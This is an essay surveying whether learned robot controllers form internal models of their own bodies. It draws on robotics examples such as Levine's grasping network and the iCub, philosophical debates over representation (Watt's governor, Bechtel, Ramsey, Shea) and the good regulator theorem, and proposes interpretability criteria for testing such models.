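# Whether embodied AI agents need internal body representations, and how interpretability can test for them

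## Robot bodies, control policies and the dispute over body models

An embodied agent senses and acts through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a walking machine or an insect in a physics simulator. How far it can reach and how hard it must push depend on the lengths and weights of its parts. Roboticists have traditionally written these facts into the control software as an explicit description of the body. Many robots now run on neural networks that learned to move from examples or by trial and error, with no such description written into them. This raises the questions of whether the networks form their own description during training and whether they need one. These questions belong to an older dispute in artificial intelligence and cognitive science over how much of skilled movement depends on internal models. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside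 trained networks, offers ways to investigate them.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot arm that picks objects out of a pile using images from a single camera. A neural network takes the current image and a candidate movement of the gripper, and predicts the probability that making that movement and then closing the fingers will produce a successful grasp. The control program scores 64 candidates, keeps the best six, draws 64 more that resemble those six, and after three such rounds sends the best movement to the arm. It repeats this process with a new image two to five times a second. The fingers close when the predicted probability of success without moving is at least 90 per cent of the probability for the best available movement. The network does not receive the arm's current pose or the camera's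 position relative to the arm.

One explanation for the successful grasp is that training has produced a representation of the arm inside the network, including where the gripper is, how big its fingers are, and how a given command will move it across the image. The network would then score each candidate command by predicting its result. Levine and colleagues describe the task in roughly these terms. They write that the network "must itself infer the outcome" from the position and orientation of the robot and gripper, because the commands are in the robot's coordinates rather than the camera's.

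The rival explanation is that the arm succeeds mostly through repeated correction. A rough preference for the right direction may be enough, because the next image shows what the last movement did and the next choice corrects it. The same work provides some support for this. The team collected its training data on between 6 and 14 arms at a time, with cameras in slightly different positions and fingers worn into different shapes. Levine and colleagues say that nobody could compute an accurate movement in advance with that much variation, yet continual correction still brought the gripper to the object. This kind of explanation is called a nonrepresentational account because it appeals to the coupling of controller, body and surroundings, without internal stand-ins. Video of the arm at work would be consistent with either explanation.

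### Policies, loops and activations

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns what an agent senses into what it does. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) write it as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, everything the policy receives at time $t$; $a_t$ is the action, the command it sends; and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. In the grasping system, the policy consists of both the network and the search over candidates.

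The arm's movement changes the next image, which affects the next movement, forming a closed loop. An open-loop controller would compute the arm's whole path from one image and carry it out without using later ones.

Besides images, observations often include joint angles, measured by sensors in the joints, and tilt and acceleration, measured by inertial sensors. Roboticists call this sensing of one's own posture and movement proprioception, a term borrowed from physiology.

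Each unit in the network takes a numerical value for a given input, called its activation. A recurrent network also carries some activations from one time step to the next, and these make up its hidden state, which can serve as a memory. The grasping network has no hidden state. At every step it starts again from the current image and one stored picture of the scene without the gripper. This limits what it could contain, because a fact about the body that only becomes apparent over several movements has to be stored in a hidden state or in a record of past observations that the policy receives as input.

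### Posture and body parameters

Information about the body can describe its posture or its parameters. Posture is the body's current configuration, such as its joint angles, and changes from moment to moment. Body parameters are lasting properties, such as the length of a limb, its mass, or the number of joints. Together they make up the body's morphology, which is its overall form, including its parts and how they join. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, makes the same distinction between a long-term representation of what the body is usually like, which he equates with the robot's body model, and a short-term representation of its present state.

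A flat arm with two joints shows why the line matters. If the upper arm has length $l_1$ and the forearm $l_2$, and the joints stand at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, then the hand is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

If a robot's upper arm is 30 cm long and its forearm is 25 cm, then with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand is 30 cm out and 25 cm up. Replacing the forearm with a 30 cm one raises the hand by 5 cm, but the joint sensors still read 0° and 90°, so the change can't be detected from those readings alone.

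Policies usually receive the arm's joint angles as input, but not the lengths of its segments. Joint angles found among a policy's activations may therefore be only a copy of the input. Finding the forearm's length would be more interesting, because the network would have had to infer it from how the arm responded to commands or how it looked in the image. The length must vary during training for this test to work. A network trained on only one arm need not represent the forearm's length as a separate quantity, because a fixed value can be built into the trained weights.

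The form of a network's actions also affects how much it needs to model the body. The grasping network scores displacements of the gripper, and the policies of Zhao and colleagues output displacements of the hand. Because motors turn joints, lower-level software has to convert these displacements into joint rotations, and in an ordinary arm that conversion uses the link lengths. A policy that outputs joint rotations directly can't rely on this conversion, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same rotation moves the hand differently from different starting postures. It is therefore worth checking whether the lower-level software already contains a body model before searching the network for one.

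### What engineers and cognitive scientists mean

The engineer's body model is a description of the body that can be used to compute the consequences of movements. Hoffmann's example is the iCub, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a four-year-old child. Its designers describe each link by two lengths and two angles, taken from the design drawings. Combining these with the current joint angles gives the position of the hand. This calculation, called forward kinematics, takes one matrix multiplication per link, from the torso outwards. The two equations above are a simple case of it.

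To reach for a cup, the robot must work out which joint angles would put its hand there. This is inverse kinematics, and it is harder than calculating the hand's position from known joint angles. A target position and orientation fix six quantities, so an arm needs at least six joints to satisfy them. The iCub has seven in each arm and can use three more in the torso, so many postures put the hand in the same place, and an optimiser has to search numerically for a good one. Kinematics covers only positions, velocities and accelerations, while dynamics also accounts for mass and relates a movement to the forces that produce it.

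Cognitive scientists have two older, less precise terms, body schema and body image. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (Hoffmann, 2022) gives the usual definition of the body schema as the system of sensorimotor capacities that work without awareness, such as those that guide a hand to a light switch in the dark. The body image is usually defined as the system of perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about one's own body. Neither term corresponds to posture or to body parameters, since a schema presumably needs both. In an earlier survey, Hoffmann warns that both are umbrella terms for a range of observations, and that nobody has identified a specific mechanism behind either.

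Still, some human abilities are hard to explain without a body representation, meaning an internal state that carries information about the body and that the agent uses in the body's place (what qualifies is a separate question). Hoffmann quotes the neuroscientist John Lisman on touching one's own ear lobe without looking. Because vision can't guide the movement, it seems to require information about the positions of both the ear and the arm.

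### "The world is its own best model"

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic argument against internal models. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, built a model of the room from their sensor readings, planned a path inside the model and then drove along it. They were extremely slow, and perception and model-building took up most of their computing time. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) used the slogan "The world is its own best model" and proposed that a robot should consult its sensors continually instead of building a model.

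Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. Its designers let no part of it hold information for longer than three seconds and allowed no internal messages between the modules that produced its behaviours. A laser-based can finder turned the robot until the arm faced a can. The finder sent nothing to the arm, whose own circuit monitored the wheels and started the reach when they stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can. To get home, the robot followed different rules at doorways depending on whether its fingers were apart or around a can.

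Herbert kept no long-lasting memory that it was on its way back. Its circuits sensed the gap between its fingers instead. Brooks warned that people who watched Herbert readily credited it with path planning and map-building, though it did neither. Likewise, seeing a learned gripper home in on an object isn't enough to conclude that it contains a model of the arm.

Brooks objected to the central, symbolic models of traditional AI, but he allowed that a robot might hold partial models suited to a task. Critics often read him as rejecting every kind of representation. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, built a map of landmarks and used it to navigate. Brooks said that how far the approach could go was an empirical question. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged it promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

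Hoffmann extends to the body the argument that a robot can do without a model of a room because the room is always there to look at. The argument seems to fit the body even better, since the body is "always there" to a greater degree than any room. A controller might sense the body whenever it needs to. Sometimes the body's mechanics can produce the right movement without any sensing. For example, a dead trout will swim upstream in the right pattern of eddies.

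Hoffmann himself raises a good objection to this, citing work by Paul Cisek and John Kalaska on reaching. Signals take time to travel through a nervous system, so control by feedback alone is limited, or at least slow. A gripper hovering over a pile of objects can wait half a second for the next image, but a stumbling leg has to be corrected before signals about the stumble can make the round trip. That correction could come from a prediction, a local reflex or the springiness of the leg itself, so the delay doesn't by itself establish that the agent has a body model.

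### From the iCub to the octopus

In practice, the two camps are the ends of a range. Hoffmann classifies body models along two axes. The first runs from explicit to implicit. In an explicit model, each number corresponds to an identifiable feature of the body and should match its true physical value. In an implicit model, information about the body is mixed into the mapping from input to action, and it need not be accurate as long as the action succeeds. The second axis runs from centralised, where one model serves every task, to distributed, where many overlapping circuits each serve one task.

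The iCub's body models are explicit and centralised. It has one model of its kinematics and one of its dynamics, and any program that needs them can use them.

The grasping network of Levine and colleagues belongs towards the other end of both axes. It does one task, another task would probably need another network, and no single weight can be identified as the length of a finger. Hoffmann nonetheless counts it among the systems that rely on models, arguing that the mechanics of the arm and gripper contribute little to its success. That seems too quick, because the network may succeed through frequent correction, without much help from either a model or the mechanics. Hoffmann also bases the classification on the system's design and does not examine its activations.

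Humans fall between the iCub and the octopus. The human brain has many areas that deal with the body, including maps of the body surface in the motor and somatosensory cortex, but these maps are distorted and serve more as an entry point than as an accurate model. Hoffmann puts the body image nearer to the iCub and the body schema nearer to the octopus.

The octopus has a brain, a large additional nervous system in its body and arms, and eight arms that can bend anywhere. Inverse kinematics for such a body would be very hard. Yoram Yekutieli and colleagues simulated an octopus arm and found that two control values, the strength of a muscle signal and its travel time, were enough to specify how the arm extends. Two more values set the direction of the arm's base. From this they conjectured that the animal reaches by making a bend in the arm, pointing the base at the target, sending the bend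 outwards, and stopping when the suckers touch something. Hoffmann observes that an animal that reaches this way may not need to know the length of its arm, a body parameter that the iCub needs.

The evidence from the octopus is limited. The reaching strategy is a hypothesis, though muscle recordings from real animals agree with it. The research that Hoffmann draws on found no map of the body in the octopus's central brain, but the brain could still hold information about the body in another form. Octopuses also move their arms in other ways. In one experiment, they guided an arm through a maze towards food in a branch they could see, using a slower searching movement that may depend on feedback.

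The passive dynamic walker is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a ramp without motors, sensors or a controller. Its gait comes entirely from the geometry and weight of its parts. It has no place on either axis because there is nothing inside it to classify. Hoffmann puts it at the direct-use end of a separate scale, which runs from model-based control to direct use of the body. The walker shows that walking does not in itself require a body representation. But it can only walk down a ramp, and the robots that people want to inspect have to do much more.

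### Inspecting and predicting learned controllers

An engineer can check the forearm length in the iCub's software against a ruler. Hoffmann lists this as an advantage of explicit models, along with their ability to work in untried postures, whereas implicit models would typically be expected to work only within the range of their examples. If a learned policy contained a usable estimate of limb length or load, an inspector could hope to read it, compare it with the real arm, and predict trouble where the two disagree. If the policy works by coupling alone, it has no such estimate, and the inspector has to study the whole loop and find out which disturbances the robot recovers from.

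With the newest kind of controller, it is harder to guess from the outside whether it has a body model. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) examines robots that run on large models pretrained on text and images from the internet. Many of these models control the robot only through the position of its gripper and a command to open or close it. This interface leaves out the joints, which Hoffmann and Patni call a kind of defining feature of a robot arm. They conclude that Brooks's objection to internal models "largely" applies to these systems too, since their strength lies in what they have learned about the world. Such a model might contain a lot of information about kitchens but almost none about the elbow of the arm it controls.

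An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how a policy can fail when nobody knows what it depends on. They trained π0, a pretrained robot policy, to put a pen into a pen holder on a table 80 cm high, using camera images and posture readings as input. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but failed all 30 with the table at 72 cm and all 30 at 90 cm. The posture readings were accurate throughout. The policy had based its movements on the absolute positions it met in training, and followed them even when the images showed the table at a different height. Without the posture readings, it succeeded in 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 at 90 cm, and adding a pair of wide-angle cameras on the wrist raised the result at 90 cm to 29. The arm never changed, so the fault concerned posture and not body parameters. In a cruder fix, the researchers kept the readings but shifted them by hand to allow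 for the new table height, and the policy again succeeded in all 30 trials at both heights.

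## What would count as a body representation

The posture readings gave Zhao and colleagues' π0 policy information about its arm, and that information affected its actions. Some researchers would say this is enough for the readings to represent the arm, but others would require much more.

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations between a network's input and its output a representation, and in that sense every neural policy has many. Philosophers who write about interpretability use the word more strictly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) likewise reserves the word for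 internal states that stand for something else. If the system is the network, the robot's arm counts as something outside it.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that encodes something, from its content, what that state encodes. In a robot policy, the vehicle might be a weighted sum of activations and the content might be the length of the forearm. An experimenter can identify one correctly but not the other, for instance by finding a state that matters for reaching but misidentifying what it encodes.

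### Watt's governor

Much of the philosophical argument has been about the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered it as an example of a system that can control something well without representing it.

A steam engine that drives looms should turn at a steady speed, but connecting another loom slows it down, and the steam supply varies too. Van Gelder described how a programmer might solve this with a device that measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the device measures the steam pressure, calculates the pressure change needed and the valve setting that would produce it, moves the valve, and starts again. The measured speed is a number that stands in for the real speed, and the later steps operate on that number.

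Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the arms drop and the valve opens. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the equation of motion for the arms:

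$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, $n\omega$ is the speed of the spindle, $l$ is the length of the arms, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ measures friction. The first term on the right is the outward throw of the spinning balls, the second is the pull of gravity that brings them back, and the third is the friction that lets them settle.

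Once the arms have settled, their velocity and acceleration are zero, so the first two terms must cancel. That gives $\cos\theta = g/\big(l(n\omega)^2\big)$. With 30 cm arms, they settle at about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 47° when it turns 66 times. Below about 55 turns a minute, they hang straight down, and the angle no longer indicates the speed.

The speed of the engine follows a second equation,

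$$I\frac{d\omega}{dt} = P_1 - P,$$

where $P_1$ is the torque (turning force) from the steam, $P$ is the opposing torque from the load, and $I$ is the inertia that resists a change of speed. The arms control $P_1$ through the valve. So speed affects the angle in one equation while the angle affects speed in the other, and both happen continuously.

Van Gelder had four arguments against calling the arm angle a representation of engine speed. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion doesn't seem to help explain it. Correlation alone wouldn't make the angle a representation of speed. The angle doesn't even correlate properly with speed, because the arms lag whenever the speed is changing, and the valve responds to them even while they lag. The argument he considered deepest is that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relation too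 subtle and complex to describe as one standing for the other.

### Bechtel's reply

The philosopher William Bechtel (1998) answers each of these in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. He accepts van Gelder's starting point, that a representation is a state that stands in for something and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel's analysis has three parts: something represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user of that information. In the governor, these are the engine's speed, the arm angle and the valve mechanism.

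The parts of Watt's governor operate on different physical principles. Steam pressure and mechanical resistance determine how fast the flywheel turns, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't directly open or close the valve, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form the valve could use. Bechtel thinks people rarely remark on this only because the device is so simple. Anyone explaining it to a puzzled onlooker would first point out that the arms register the speed.

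Bechtel doesn't see the lag as a problem, because a representation can be late or wrong. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of an instrument built to detect radiation leaks that has only given false alarms, because no leak has ever occurred. Its alarms still represent leaks because their purpose is to signal them. He also sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something while the two influence each other.

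Bechtel seems right on these last two points. Weinberger notes that the account of the engine changes little if we treat the arms as responding instantly, so the lag is a detail. A speedometer needle shows a car's speed even though it is also part of a loop of mutual influence, in which the needle follows the speed, the driver's foot responds to the needle, and the speed responds to the foot. Chalmers is about as permissive as Bechtel and thinks that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature.

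Van Gelder's point about explanation is harder to dismiss. Given the valve's characteristics, the two equations predict what the governor will do, and the word "represents" appears in neither. Bechtel's description adds an account of what the arms are for. An engineer replacing the arms with an electrical sensor would know from this account what the sensor had to deliver. That is useful, though perhaps not very useful for a machine with so few parts.

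Weinberger's analysis also raises a difficulty that Bechtel doesn't address. The governor doesn't keep the engine's speed constant, although engineers and philosophers usually describe it that way. Under a heavier load the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, because the arms must hang lower to let in more steam, and they only hang lower if the engine turns more slowly. Once the engine settles, the load determines how much torque the steam must supply, which determines both the arm angle and the speed. The angle therefore carries information about the load as well as the speed, and Weinberger takes the governor's distinctive function to be matching the steam supply to the load. The angle could then represent speed, load or the amount of steam required. Bechtel's three-part analysis supports the claim that there is a stand-in without settling what it stands for. The same problem arises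 for a robot policy if some activation rises whenever the robot's arm picks up a heavy box. The activation might stand for the weight of the box, the effort of the motors or the sag of the arm.

The governor may also have been a poor example. Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that opponents of representation rely too much on intuitions about simple devices like it, and suggests the MONIAC as a better comparison. In this hydraulic computer from 1949, water flowing between tanks plainly represented money moving through a national economy, even though the flows were continuous and affected one another, just as in the governor. Van Gelder himself, writing with Robert Port, allowed that the states, trajectories and parameter settings of a dynamical system can be representations. The mathematics used to describe a controller therefore doesn't settle whether it has representations.

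### Absent things and emulators

Bechtel admits that the governor isn't a particularly interesting case of representation, and he suspects that van Gelder and his allies mainly objected to richer kinds. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the best-known case for the richer kinds in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They accepted that much skilled behaviour may not need internal stand-ins, but argued that some problems are "representation-hungry". One group of these problems involves things that are absent, don't exist or might have been otherwise, as in planning for next week. The other involves features that are present but have no consistent physical appearance, such as being valuable, since valuable objects don't look, sound or feel alike.

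Posture is rarely absent in this sense, but the consequences of a movement the robot hasn't made are, so deciding whether a leg will reach across a gap looks representation-hungry. The mass of a limb may belong to the second group, because it makes an arm sag when held still, respond sluggishly when it starts to move and overshoot when it stops, and these effects have no simple sensory pattern in common. But Bechtel expects that many tasks thought to need a representation don't, and he credits dynamicists with making people ask the question case by case.

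*Towards a Cognitive Robotics*, by Clark and Rick Grush (1999), proposes a mechanism that would meet the demand. An emulator is a circuit that receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the sensory feedback the command should cause. Its first use is to compensate for delay. If a hand moves at one metre per second and feedback takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the feedback shows the hand 10 cm behind its current position. A controller that uses the emulator's prediction can correct the movement without waiting for the feedback.

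Clark and Grush were more interested in the emulator's ability to run while disconnected from the body, which they regarded as the mark of a full-blooded internal representation. With the motors disconnected, the emulator can still take in commands and produce mock feedback, so the agent can try out a reach without making it. The governor can't do anything like this, because if its spindle comes loose from the engine, its arms drop whatever the engine is doing.

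Grush later expanded the proposal into a general theory, in *The Emulation Theory of Representation* (2004), using a standard engineering method called the Kalman filter. In simplified form, the filter updates its estimate of the body's state, $\hat{s}$, in two steps:

$$\hat{s}^-_t = f(\hat{s}_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{s}_t = \hat{s}^-_t + K\big(o_t - h(\hat{s}^-_t)\big)$$

The function $f$ predicts how the last command, $a_{t-1}$, changed the body. The function $h$ then predicts the resulting sensor reading, and the filter compares it with the actual reading, $o_t$. $K$ sets how strongly any mismatch corrects the estimate. If the sensor readings stop, there is no correction and $f$ alone updates the estimate, usually with growing error.

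The function $f$ must reflect the arm's lengths and masses to predict correctly, but it needn't contain them as separate quantities. Grush distinguishes emulators that only store which feedback followed which command from "articulated" ones, whose parts correspond to quantities such as the elbow's angle or the arm's inertia. A table of past commands and their results could run well offline without any part that represents the forearm's length.

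### The case against, and a middle position

The psychologist François Tonneau lists Anthony Chemero's "radical embodiment" alongside van Gelder's approach as challenges to the view that the mind is a representational system. In *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), Chemero concedes that one can usually add a representational story to a dynamical explanation, but argues that the story adds nothing once we have the equations. He relies heavily on ecological psychology, which looks to the surroundings, not the head, for the information that guides action. Ecological psychologists could answer the problem of the gap by pointing out that a standing animal's eyes are at a fixed height above the ground, so its view already gives the sizes of things relative to its body. The animal could learn which gaps it can cross without storing the length of its legs.

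Chemero's objection is strong for the governor but weaker for a network with millions of weights. Anyone with the network's file has its equations, but there are too many of them to explain anything to a human reader. The description "this state stands for the load" would be useful if it correctly predicted what the robot would do when someone altered the state.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a different objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). A tree's rings vary with its age, but they aren't true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that nobody has explained how this kind of variation could produce content, meaning something that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. They conclude that basic perception and skilled movement have no content, and that content begins with language and shared social practices. On this view, no experiment on a robot's activations could establish that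 they represent its body, because such experiments show only covariation and causal influence. Hutto and Myin could still accept every result an inspector cares about, such as finding that an internal state follows the load and that the grip fails when the state doesn't match the load, and would object only to calling the state a representation.

William Ramsey raises a more serious problem for Bechtel's view. *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how its role in the system amounts to representing, rather than merely passing on an effect. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. He gives the example of a gun's firing pin, which moves when someone pulls the trigger and sets off the cartridge. One could say that the pin carries information about the trigger for the cartridge to use, but no one would learn anything from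 that. Ramsey thinks many supposed representations in neuroscience are relays of this kind, cells that respond to some condition and cause whatever comes next. Watt's arms seem to be relays too. Ramsey does accept internal models and maps as representations, because the system uses the relations among their parts as a substitute for relations in the world.

Nicholas Shea takes a middle position in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts from what a system reliably achieves and has come to achieve through natural selection, learning or a similar process, then asks which relations between internal states and the world explain that success. A relation may be a correlation, as between the arm angle and the engine's speed, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the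 ground. An internal state represents whatever the explanatory relation connects it to. Since learning is one of the processes Shea accepts, a trained policy can have representations. On this account, an activation in the heavy box example represents weight if training rewarded the arm for holding boxes level and the activation's correlation with weight explains how the arm does so.

### Five criteria

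These positions suggest five things to look for inside a policy. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out the first three in testable form in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The other two come from the literature on emulators and models.

**Information.** The state has to vary with the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with mutual information, $I(h;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the amount by which knowing the activations $h$ reduces uncertainty $H$ about a property $Z$. They want it to be high enough for a probe, a small model trained on the activations, to predict the property. Suppose half the robots in a test have 25 cm forearms and half have 30 cm. The uncertainty is then one bit, and a state that always differs between the two groups removes all of it. If every forearm is 25 cm, there is no uncertainty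 to remove, and the measure is zero whatever the network contains. Harding requires information, and so did Fred Dretske, who based his theory of representation on it. Shea accepts it as one of two routes to representation. Millikan doesn't require it, as the radiation alarm shows, and Bechtel agrees with her, though he calls covariation a primary tool for finding representations in practice.

The **use** criterion requires later processing to depend on the state because of the information it carries. Harding, Bechtel, Millikan and Shea all require this in some form. Bechtel quotes a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell that includes it, under which X designates Y for a process if the process's behaviour depends on Y when it takes X as input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test is to remove the information through an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state, and see whether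 performance falls. The removal has to be precise. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that one established method of erasing information can't distinguish the intended property from others that vary with it. They also describe a similar dispute over language models. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that researchers had found states carrying information about truth without showing that the models used them, and later work added interventions.

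An internal state counts as a body representation only if it can misrepresent the body. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this to mean that an experimenter can copy the relevant information from one situation into another and predictably make the network mistake the second for the first. For example, if a controller for a 25 cm forearm receives the internal state for a 30 cm forearm, the hand should stop about 5 cm short of its target, along the line of the forearm. Erratic movement would not be enough, because damage alone could cause it. Bechtel also considers the possibility of misrepresentation essential. Hutto and Myin do too, but they deny that this kind of evidence could establish it.

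**Persistence.** The state has to remain available when the sensory input that normally supports it is gone. Clark and Grush require this of full-blooded representations, while Bechtel, Shea and Chalmers set no such condition. The state also has to stay correct, because a sensor reading that freezes when a cable breaks is still available. An estimate of posture should keep changing correctly as the arm moves, whereas a stored limb length should stay the same.

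**Structure.** The state has to fit into a larger arrangement that gives correct results for movements the agent hasn't practised. Ramsey accepts this kind of structure as meeting his challenge. It resembles Grush's articulated emulators and Shea's structural correspondence, although Shea doesn't require it where a correlation is enough. An engineer's body model has this structure by design.

None of these authors proposes all five as a single test. A state that has the first three counts as a representation for Bechtel, Harding or Chalmers, but Ramsey could still dismiss it as a relay.

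### An encoder, a reflex and a stored length

Three simple examples from a robot show how much depends on the choice of definition. The first is the reading from an elbow encoder. The second is a reflex that stiffens the knee when a foot sensor registers more than a set load. The third is the length of the forearm, stored in the control software, as in the iCub.

| | Encoder reading | Load reflex | Stored forearm length |
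|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, about posture | Yes, about load | Only across arms of different lengths |
| Use | Only if later processing depends on it | Yes, for one response | Yes, in computing the hand's position |
| Error | A slipped encoder misplaces the hand | A jammed sensor stiffens an unloaded leg | A replaced forearm makes the hand miss |
| Persistence | No | No | Yes |
| Structure | Not by itself | No | Yes, combined with joint angles |

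The encoder reading carries information about the elbow as long as the encoder works. Whether a policy uses the reading, as π0 did, has to be tested. The reading can also be wrong: if the encoder slips by 5°, a controller that relies on it will act as though the elbow were 5° from its true position. But the reading stops when someone unplugs the encoder, and one angle isn't enough to locate the hand. By Bechtel's standard, the reading represents posture. Because the engineers supplied it, though, it isn't evidence of what the policy has learned to represent.

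The reflex also meets the first three criteria. Its signal varies with the load, the knee responds to it, and a jammed sensor causes the wrong response. This is a problem for anyone who thinks those criteria are sufficient, because the reflex is the kind of direct link between sensing and action that Brooks built into Herbert to avoid internal models. Ramsey would compare the signal to the firing pin. An encoder reading may go to many parts of a controller while the reflex signal goes to one, but that is a difference of degree, since a firing pin that set off several cartridges would still be a relay.

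The stored length is the clearest case of a body representation, though it does worst on the information criterion. It never varies on a single robot, so a probe would have no variation to detect. The number is linked to the arm because the designers took it from the drawings and would have entered a different one for a different arm. It easily meets the other criteria. It stays in memory with every sensor off, and the equations for the flat arm combine it with any pair of joint angles, including pairs the robot has never tried. If someone fits a longer forearm without updating the number, the computed position of the hand is wrong in a predictable way.

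Learned controllers contain many things that are harder to classify than these. Suppose an engineer adjusts the strength of the knee reflex by trial and error until a 12 kg robot stops buckling. A 20 kg robot would have ended up with a stronger setting, so across robots the setting carries information about mass. The leg's behaviour depends on the setting, which would be wrong for a heavier robot and persists with the sensors unplugged, so it meets every criterion except structure. Training adjusts a network's weights in a similar way, and a network trained on a single body may hold a lot of this tuning. Chalmers allows that a network's weights can encode standing beliefs while its activations encode the ones active at the moment, so tuning could still count as representation even though it is in the weights. But the reflex setting has no role outside its one response, whereas the robot could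 also use a stored value for its mass to work out how hard to push off for a jump.

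## Theoretical arguments that good control requires a model

Several theorems appear to show, roughly, that every successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. But the word "model" has different senses in them, and most are weaker than the sense that matters when looking for a body representation inside a network. If successful control required a model in that stronger sense, any robot that moved well would contain a model of its body, and researchers would only have to find it.

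### The good regulator theorem

The best known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented it as proof that anyone who designs a regulator (their word for a controller) has to make a model. They added that a brain that efficiently keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

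In the proof, the state of the system, $S$, and the regulator's response, $R$, together determine the outcome, $Z$. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. $S$ covers the movements of the bird and gun, $R$ covers events in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z)$, is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

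The best possible regulator's responses to a given state must all lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome was already more common, so it would not be the best. With two outcomes, for example, moving from a 50:50 split to 60:40 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. The regulator can therefore keep one response to each state and drop the rest without changing the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators does this, so its response is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

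This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may do just as well without being models, and call those "unnecessarily complex". A bigger problem is that $h$ can be almost any function. If an arm holds up boxes of different weights by pushing as hard as each box requires, its push is a function of the weight, which sounds like a model. If the boxes rest on a table, the arm can keep them still by doing nothing, which is also a function of the weight, but a constant one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, that a constant response would count as a model. Entropy also measures only how consistent the outcomes are, not whether anyone wants them, so the outcomes of an arm that dropped every box would have zero entropy.

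Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof tacitly assumes the regulator can respond directly to the true state, so a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. His first repair gives the regulator only sensor readings, but assumes they contain enough information to work out the state. The best simple regulator then behaves like one that reconstructs the state and responds to it, though a well-tuned reflex could produce the same responses without the reconstruction. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows the outcome to be partly random.

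Conant and Ashby answered the idea that feedback alone could be enough by distinguishing regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the error it produces. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, but in a stream of icy air, sensors in the skin trigger the heating before the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby considered control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must occur before it can act. That is true, but the error can matter little. With the grasping arm of Levine and colleagues, for example, the remaining error is harmless as long as the fingers close around the object.

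### What a memory has to hold

Wentworth's second repair comes closer to describing what is inside the controller. Suppose a robot briefly lifts a closed box, puts it down, and is later told to throw it, carry it or put it on a high shelf. The robot can't know in advance which instruction will come, so it has to remember anything about the weight that might affect how it follows any of them. If it must also store as little as possible, it should remember nothing else. Wentworth proves that the contents of its memory must then correspond exactly to the posterior, which is the probabilities of the possible weights given what the robot felt when it lifted the box. Two lifts therefore leave the same memory if and only if they justify the same probabilities.

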